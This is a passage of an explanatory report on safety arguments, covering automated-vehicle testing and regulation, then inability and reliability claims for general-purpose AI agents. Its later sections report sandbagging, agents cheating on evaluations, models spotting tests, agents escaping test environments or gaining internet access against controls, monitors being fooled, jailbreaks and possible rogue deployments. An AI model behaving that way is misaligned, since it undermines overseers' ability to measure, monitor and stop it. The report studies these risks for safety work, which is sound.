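Missing evidence counts against release in this method. For example, under a simple Bayesian rule with a flat prior, a scenario that the truck has passed 100 times out of 100 gets an estimated failure rate of 1 in 102, while 10,000 passes out of 10,000 lower the estimate to 1 in 10,002. A rarely tested scenario therefore adds a lot to the estimated risk, which gives engineers a reason to test it more.

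A second tool, BreakPoint, adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software and searches for combinations that cause a simulated collision. In one case, it found that the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on industrial roads. Kodiak estimates that its trucks would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles to encounter this once.

Smith presents the two tools as a way to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. That is plausible for faults in signals that BreakPoint can alter, but Kodiak also has to estimate how common each signal error is on the road. The article gives no collision rates or acceptance threshold, so outsiders can use it to judge the method but not whether the trucks are safe enough.

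### What regulators accept

#### The European Union

The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022. The European Commission wrote in the regulation's recitals that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each intended use, such as a shuttle or a parking system. The regulation originally covered only small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

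The European Commission began to relax this limit in March 2026 with an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment removed the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The recitals, which the Norwegian legal site Europalov reproduces, give two reasons for starting with valet parking: manufacturers already had systems ready for mass production, and United Nations rules on steering and braking now accommodated them.

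The cap on other vehicles limits how many people a faulty design can affect, but it permits a lot of driving. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis, each covering 200 kilometres a day, would drive about 110 million kilometres in a year.

#### The United Nations

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

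The rules exist in two forms. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, rather than within about a month as UN News expected.

The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is not binding until countries write it into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft requires a safety case but sets no single performance threshold. So two national authorities could read the same evidence and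 reach different decisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomes the rules but regards them as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

#### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no such standard yet covers how an automated car drives. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, began work on one on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda lists the work at its earliest stage and schedules the first request for public comment for October 2026. A national strategy followed in September, and the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*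 promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency".

NHTSA plans to list behaviours that every automated car must master and to specify an objective test for each. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends and wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies.

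That certainty conflicts with O'Malley's warning, because a manufacturer can prepare a car for a published test. NHTSA could publish the procedure but draw the exact values at random. The car in the coverage example braked late only at gaps between 21 and 24 metres. If 50 gaps were drawn at random from between 5 and 60 metres, there would be a 94% chance that at least one fell in that range. But with random values, two identical cars could get different results, which Morrison wants to avoid.

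Congress is considering a safety-case requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), dated 5 February. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill five days later and that it would also override state laws on automated vehicles. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to the draft because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. If a regulator sees a safety case only after a crash, it can use the document to assign blame, but it is too late to prevent the launch. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still considered the SELF DRIVE Act the leading bill, while a separate transport bill contained similar provisions for commercial vehicles.

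For now, NHTSA mostly acts after an incident. Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports, which also cover driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

### Who carries the remaining risk

None of these rules requires proof that a car is safe before it drives among the public, because nobody can supply it. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 for leaving the uncertainty about safety unresolved during approval. He argues that it moves part of the testing onto public roads and relies on adjusting both the cars and the rules afterwards. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment that keeps expanding.

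Describing deployment as an experiment is largely accurate. The RAND figures in the first section show that a developer can't confirm a death rate before launch, so some of the evidence has to come from cars already in service. Whether the experiment is acceptable depends on how the company and the regulator run it. A drug trial also exposes people to unknown risks, but the participants consent, their number grows in stages, and an independent board can stop the trial. Robotaxi passengers choose to take part, but pedestrians and other drivers don't, so limits on the number of cars and clear rules for stopping are more important.

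#### Releasing in stages

A small fleet limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash per million kilometres, and the company needs 30 days to recognise and stop it. If each car drives 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 100 covers 600,000 kilometres in that time and has an average of 0.6 such crashes, compared with 60 for a fleet of 10,000.

NHTSA now uses this approach for vehicles that need an exemption from federal standards, such as those without manual controls. It previously set fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life. Under the procedure it announced in June 2025, a company may start with a small, slow service in one area, and NHTSA can widen or change the permission as the technology develops or safety problems appear.

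Staging is much less effective against rare faults. The same 100 cars would take almost 14 years to encounter a failure that occurs once per 100 million kilometres. A first stage without failures is therefore weak evidence about rare failures in the next stage, and the company will discover some of them only when the fleet is large.

Monitoring can give earlier warning if it covers more than crashes. Before launch, the developer can predict how often the fleet will meet close cut-ins, brake hard or ask for remote help, then compare those predictions with what happens. If the developer assumed one close cut-in per 10,000 kilometres in the safety case, the fleet should meet about ten in 100,000 kilometres. If that rate were right, the chance of meeting 25 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. After a count that high, the developer would need to correct the exposure figures, even if there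 had been no crashes.

A company under commercial pressure may be slow to act on such a warning, so it helps if the company and the regulator agree on the response in advance. They could decide, for example, that after a second failure of the same kind the company must reduce the fleet to its previous size. They would still have to tolerate some false alarms, because a threshold low enough to catch a real problem early will sometimes be crossed by chance.

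### When the software or the city changes

Evidence from service accumulates slowly, while developers update their software often. If the 100 cars get a new version every month, they drive 600,000 kilometres on each version. If no failure occurs, that distance alone supports only the claim that the failure rate is below one per 200,000 kilometres. Any stronger claim about the current version depends on showing that the update didn't make the car worse.

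Developers can check this by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues consider replay a substitute for a new road test after a software change, if the developer has validated the replay. However, the other road users in a recording respond to what the old version did. If the new version brakes half a second later, developers can't tell from the recording how the driver behind would have reacted.

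When comparing two software versions, engineers need to examine each scenario that the new version fails and the old one passed, because an update can create new problems even if it reduces the total number of failures. Suppose both versions run through 100,000 scenarios, and the new one passes 60 that the old one failed but fails 40 that the old one passed. The new version has 20 fewer failures in total, but it has up to 40 new problems, any of which could be serious. Waymo's software release of August 2025, after which some cars drove past stopped school buses, shows why this check is needed.

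New hardware invalidates more of the evidence. A camera with a different resolution or mounting position records different images, and mounting it on another vehicle can affect its measurements because the vibration differs. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that a full road test is still necessary after such a change. They found a 2021 press release about a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but no published method for checking that the converted data are valid.

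When a service moves to a new city, the software may stay the same, but the car will encounter some conditions more or less often. In the left-turn example from the section on coverage, the car failed about six times per million turns, mostly in light fog, which affected 0.1% of turns. In a city where light fog affects 2% of turns, the same car would fail about 101 times per million, almost 17 times as often. The developer can calculate this from the old test results and the new city's weather records before driving there.

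That calculation is valid only if the car fails as often in each class as it did before. Fog may be denser near a harbour, and local drivers may leave smaller gaps. The developer can keep the measurements of braking and sensor range but has to sample each class again on local roads. Trams, unfamiliar signs or different rules for school buses need new scenarios, because the old results contain no failure rate to reweight.

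## Making safety claims for general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent's developer can use hard tasks to argue for safety in two opposite ways. A *reliability claim* is that the agent does its work correctly up to some level of difficulty, so a pass on a hard task is reassuring. An *inability claim* is that the agent can't do tasks hard enough to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network on its own, so a failure is reassuring. Carmakers make only reliability claims, because a car is more dangerous when it drives badly.

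### What each claim needs from a difficulty score

| | Reliability claim | Inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring result | The agent passes | The agent fails |
| What the score has to show | The tests are at least as hard as the real work | The tests are no harder than the harmful task |
| Result over many attempts | Nearly every attempt succeeds | No attempt succeeds |
| Sources of false reassurance | Lenient grading, leaked answers, cheating | Weak prompting, broken tests, too few attempts, deliberate failure |

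Neither claim holds for an agent that can do a task but not reliably. If it succeeds in 20% of its runs, it has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 runs, but almost no chance of 12 successes. For hacking exercises, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) therefore reports how often a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

Even that can miss an ability. OpenAI had earlier given its ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at an exercise in gaining extra privileges on a small network, and all failed. When it allowed 30 attempts, one succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 1 in 30 has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

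Weak prompting is a larger problem because more attempts don't fix it. An agent's performance depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. In November 2025 METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who had tried only the Codex scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model.

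A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free driving, 300 failed attempts in a row show that an agent's success rate is below 1%, but only if the agent was trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test could fail all 300 attempts and succeed later.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a good example of an inability claim because the assumptions are explicit. METR spent three weeks on it before the release. According to OpenAI, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to

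- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
- mislead researchers significantly about its abilities, or sabotage AI development
- replicate itself and keep running outside human control

METR added that all this would probably still be true after another improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's previous model, o3, to GPT-5.

#### From two hours to a tenfold speed-up

The main measurement was GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. No formula converts a time horizon into a research speed-up, so METR had to argue that two hours was far too short.

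METR explained part of this reasoning three months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Engineers have to review, correct and understand the code that an agent writes. METR thinks this probably takes more than 10% of the time they would need to write it themselves, at least in some areas. If it takes 12%, even an agent that writes everything instantly makes engineers only about eight times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires agents that need almost no supervision, and an agent that fails half of its two-hour tasks needs a lot.

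Evidence from real work supported the same conclusion. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, even though the best models of the time already had horizons of about an hour.

#### The extra assumptions

The horizon is evidence of inability only if GPT-5 performed as well as it could. METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and where METR was confident that the failures were real, not caused by broken tests. METR also used another model to review GPT-5's written reasoning in 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the task and METR.

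METR couldn't check everything from outside, so it asked OpenAI about the points on which its argument depended:

| OpenAI's assurance | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning | A clean review of the reasoning would mean little |
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | The model could regain them after the test |
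| OpenAI knew of no tools or techniques that drastically improve performance | The measured horizon could be far below the real one |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results | METR could be missing the most important data |

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which used a similar list, states that METR had not independently verified the answers and assumed they were true.

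The GPT-5 argument was fairly strong because the margin was wide. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the model would have failed half of the tasks that take a person 4.5 hours. But METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, and someone could steal it during that time. METR therefore also considered the next improvement.

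### When agents outgrew the tests

By November 2025 the best models could complete many of METR's original tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR could still make an inability claim for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the claim relied more on a forecast. The forecast combined plausible growth rates with plausible current horizons and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Its 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. To be cautious, METR used 20 hours and judged that even this was too short for a tenfold speed-up or for uncontrolled replication. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

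Longer tasks gave only a few months' relief. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By June, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how evaluators treated cheating, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
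| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as success had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon much less, from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR's standard is to count cheating as failure. This is clearly right for a reliability claim, because the user wanted the work done. It is less cautious for an inability claim, because an agent that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly. Finding a flaw in the test software is also a skill that could cause harm.

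METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research. It was also somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, so better behaviour alone would not show that the model was safer.

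OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI acted outside their test environment. No task-difficulty score had covered this event.

The inability claim has failed in at least one field. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, a developer has to base the safety argument on safeguards rather than on an inability to hack.

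### What replaced the inability claim

#### Ability, motive and opportunity

METR now assesses whole companies as well as single models at release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

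According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

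The last part of the claim is still about inability, but the difficulty of a rogue deployment now depends on how well the company maintains its monitoring, as well as on the agent. To test Anthropic's defences, a METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Catching a model this way depends on models continuing to write their plans down.

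#### Safety cases

An argument with this many parts is close to a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to "a given context". For a robotaxi, that context is its operational design domain, but the context for a general-purpose agent is much harder to specify.

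OpenAI began to move in this direction after the July incident. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

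On 18 November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through three stages: research, use by employees and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. Later, when the model has more access, its alignment and the software that blocks dangerous requests matter more.

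The layers resemble the redundant sensors in BMW's safety argument. If four independent layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions gets past all four. But a model that hides its intentions could both pass the alignment tests and deceive the monitors. The layers would then not fail independently, and multiplying the four miss rates could greatly underestimate the risk.

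Outsiders also have limited power to check such a case. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What carries over from driving

Inability claims concern the most extreme harms. A company that wants an agent to delete old log files or answer customers also needs a reliability claim. The risk sum from the first section still applies, but the figures for it are hard to get because users choose what to ask, some of them are hostile, and harm has no natural unit such as a crash.

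#### Permissions as a domain

An agent's developer can limit what the agent is able to do, much as a robotaxi's developer limits the conditions in which it drives. Suppose the agent in the log-deletion job picks a wrong file in one job out of 500, which at 10,000 jobs a day means 20 mistakes a day. If the agent is only allowed to move files into a holding folder for 30 days, and administrators notice 95% of the mistakes in that time, permanent losses fall to one a day, even though the agent is no more accurate than before.

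Developers can also limit who can use an agent. OpenAI restricts some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities to vetted defenders and researchers, as 日本時事新聞 describes. OpenAI requires its own programmers, by default, to use a system that checks potentially risky actions and refers them back to the programmer.

These limits support a safety claim only if they hold. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet despite controls meant to prevent this. Monitoring software detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This greatly shortens the delay in stopping a job, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the breach.

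#### Exposure from usage logs

Records of how people use an agent are a fairly close equivalent to traffic recordings. Before letting employees use a new model outside isolation, OpenAI reruns recorded sessions from its programming assistant and looks at how the model behaves. Unlike a set of deliberately hard tests, this gives more weight to common kinds of work.

Deception rates can differ enough to matter between tests designed to provoke deception and ordinary use. In tests of the first kind, the safety company Apollo Research found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI found signs of deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. The two methods measured somewhat different things, but both suggest that GPT-5 was more honest than o3. Only OpenAI's method gives much indication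 of how often a user would encounter deception.

Logs go out of date when the agent improves, because people start giving it harder work:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long jobs | 5% | 25% |
| Failure rate, short jobs | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate, long jobs | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate overall | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The new agent is twice as reliable at both kinds of job, yet users see more failures because the mix of jobs has changed. From the old logs, the developer would have predicted an overall failure rate of about 1%. Putze and colleagues raised the same problem for cars, but an agent's mix of jobs can change much faster than traffic does.

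#### Repeated trials of one job

A company with a specific job for an agent can avoid much of this by testing the agent on that job repeatedly, with realistic variations. A general time horizon is a poor substitute, since METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software could therefore have one of only one to three minutes when it has to click through a website.

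The trials are only as reliable as their grading, and METR's agents scored much lower when people judged their work than when software did. The company also has to decide what counts as harm. It can set a separate acceptance criterion for each serious event rather than rating all harms on one scale. Such events include permanently deleting a customer's data, sending a confidential file outside the company or making a payment without approval.

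#### Forecasting rare outputs

Repeated trials can't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues proposed forecasting such failures with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that de Gelder and Op den Camp applied to hard braking.

The method starts with the *elicitation probability* of each request, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad output. This can be measured even when it is tiny. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so researchers can calculate the chance of one specific output without waiting for it to appear. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

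score = −log(−log p)

For the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to this trend in a small sample and extrapolate it to the number of requests expected in use.

Here is an invented example with a sample of 1,000 requests:

| Share of requests | Their elicitation probability is at least | Basis |
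|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Adding up the whole curve gives about one bad output per million requests. A test with one response to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no bad outputs, but 10 million requests in deployment would produce about ten.

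Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The last row of the table extrapolates to 10,000 times the sample size, so it would be less trustworthy. The forecast also holds only if future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. A new group of users could change that distribution, much as a new city does for a robotaxi.

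#### Hostile users

People who want a bad output search for requests that work rather than drawing them at random. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 gave a safe response to 99.5% of requests about non-violent crime that used a known *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. If every attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. A successful trick can also spread online within hours, making a very rare request common.

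Weighting by past exposure is therefore misleading for attacks. A more suitable measure is how much time, money or skill an attacker needs to succeed, which is also a difficulty score, but for the attacker. A developer can raise that difficulty by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts.

### Whether anyone can draw a bounded domain

Optimists can point to Christensen and colleagues' method for deriving a domain from recorded data, described in the second section. Christensen and colleagues note that Europe's aviation safety agency already applies the idea of an operational design domain to any AI-based system, and that software can monitor whether a system is still inside its domain. The developer can update the boundary as new data arrive.

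The examples Christensen and colleagues use have a few numerical parameters, such as altitude and speed, and nearby values usually mean similar conditions. Requests in ordinary language can have almost the same wording but call for opposite actions, as with "Delete the logs we no longer need" and "delete the logs we now need". A developer would probably use another language model to decide which requests are inside the operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain.

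Sceptics also object that an agent can leave its domain by its own actions. A robotaxi may end up outside its permitted conditions because of heavy rain, whereas an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task may search for a way around it. OpenAI also expects new and unpredictable complexity at each new level of ability, so a boundary that holds for one model may not hold for its successor.

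The optimists' case is much stronger for an agent with one job. Imagine an agent that answers customers of an online shop and can issue refunds of up to £50 each and £5,000 a day. If the payment system enforces those limits and the agent can't change them, the agent can't refund more than £5,000 a day, whatever a customer writes and however the model reasons. The shop can make that claim without listing possible requests. It would still need evidence that the agent doesn't reveal one customer's address to another, because the refund limits don't prevent that.

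The company that built the underlying model has a harder task, because it also sells the model to people who will give it permission to use a bank account, change a code repository or control a laboratory. The company can test the model's general tendencies and publish the results, but it doesn't know most of those permissions in advance. The shop can complete a safety case for its own agent, but has to redo the parts that depend on the model whenever the supplier replaces the model.
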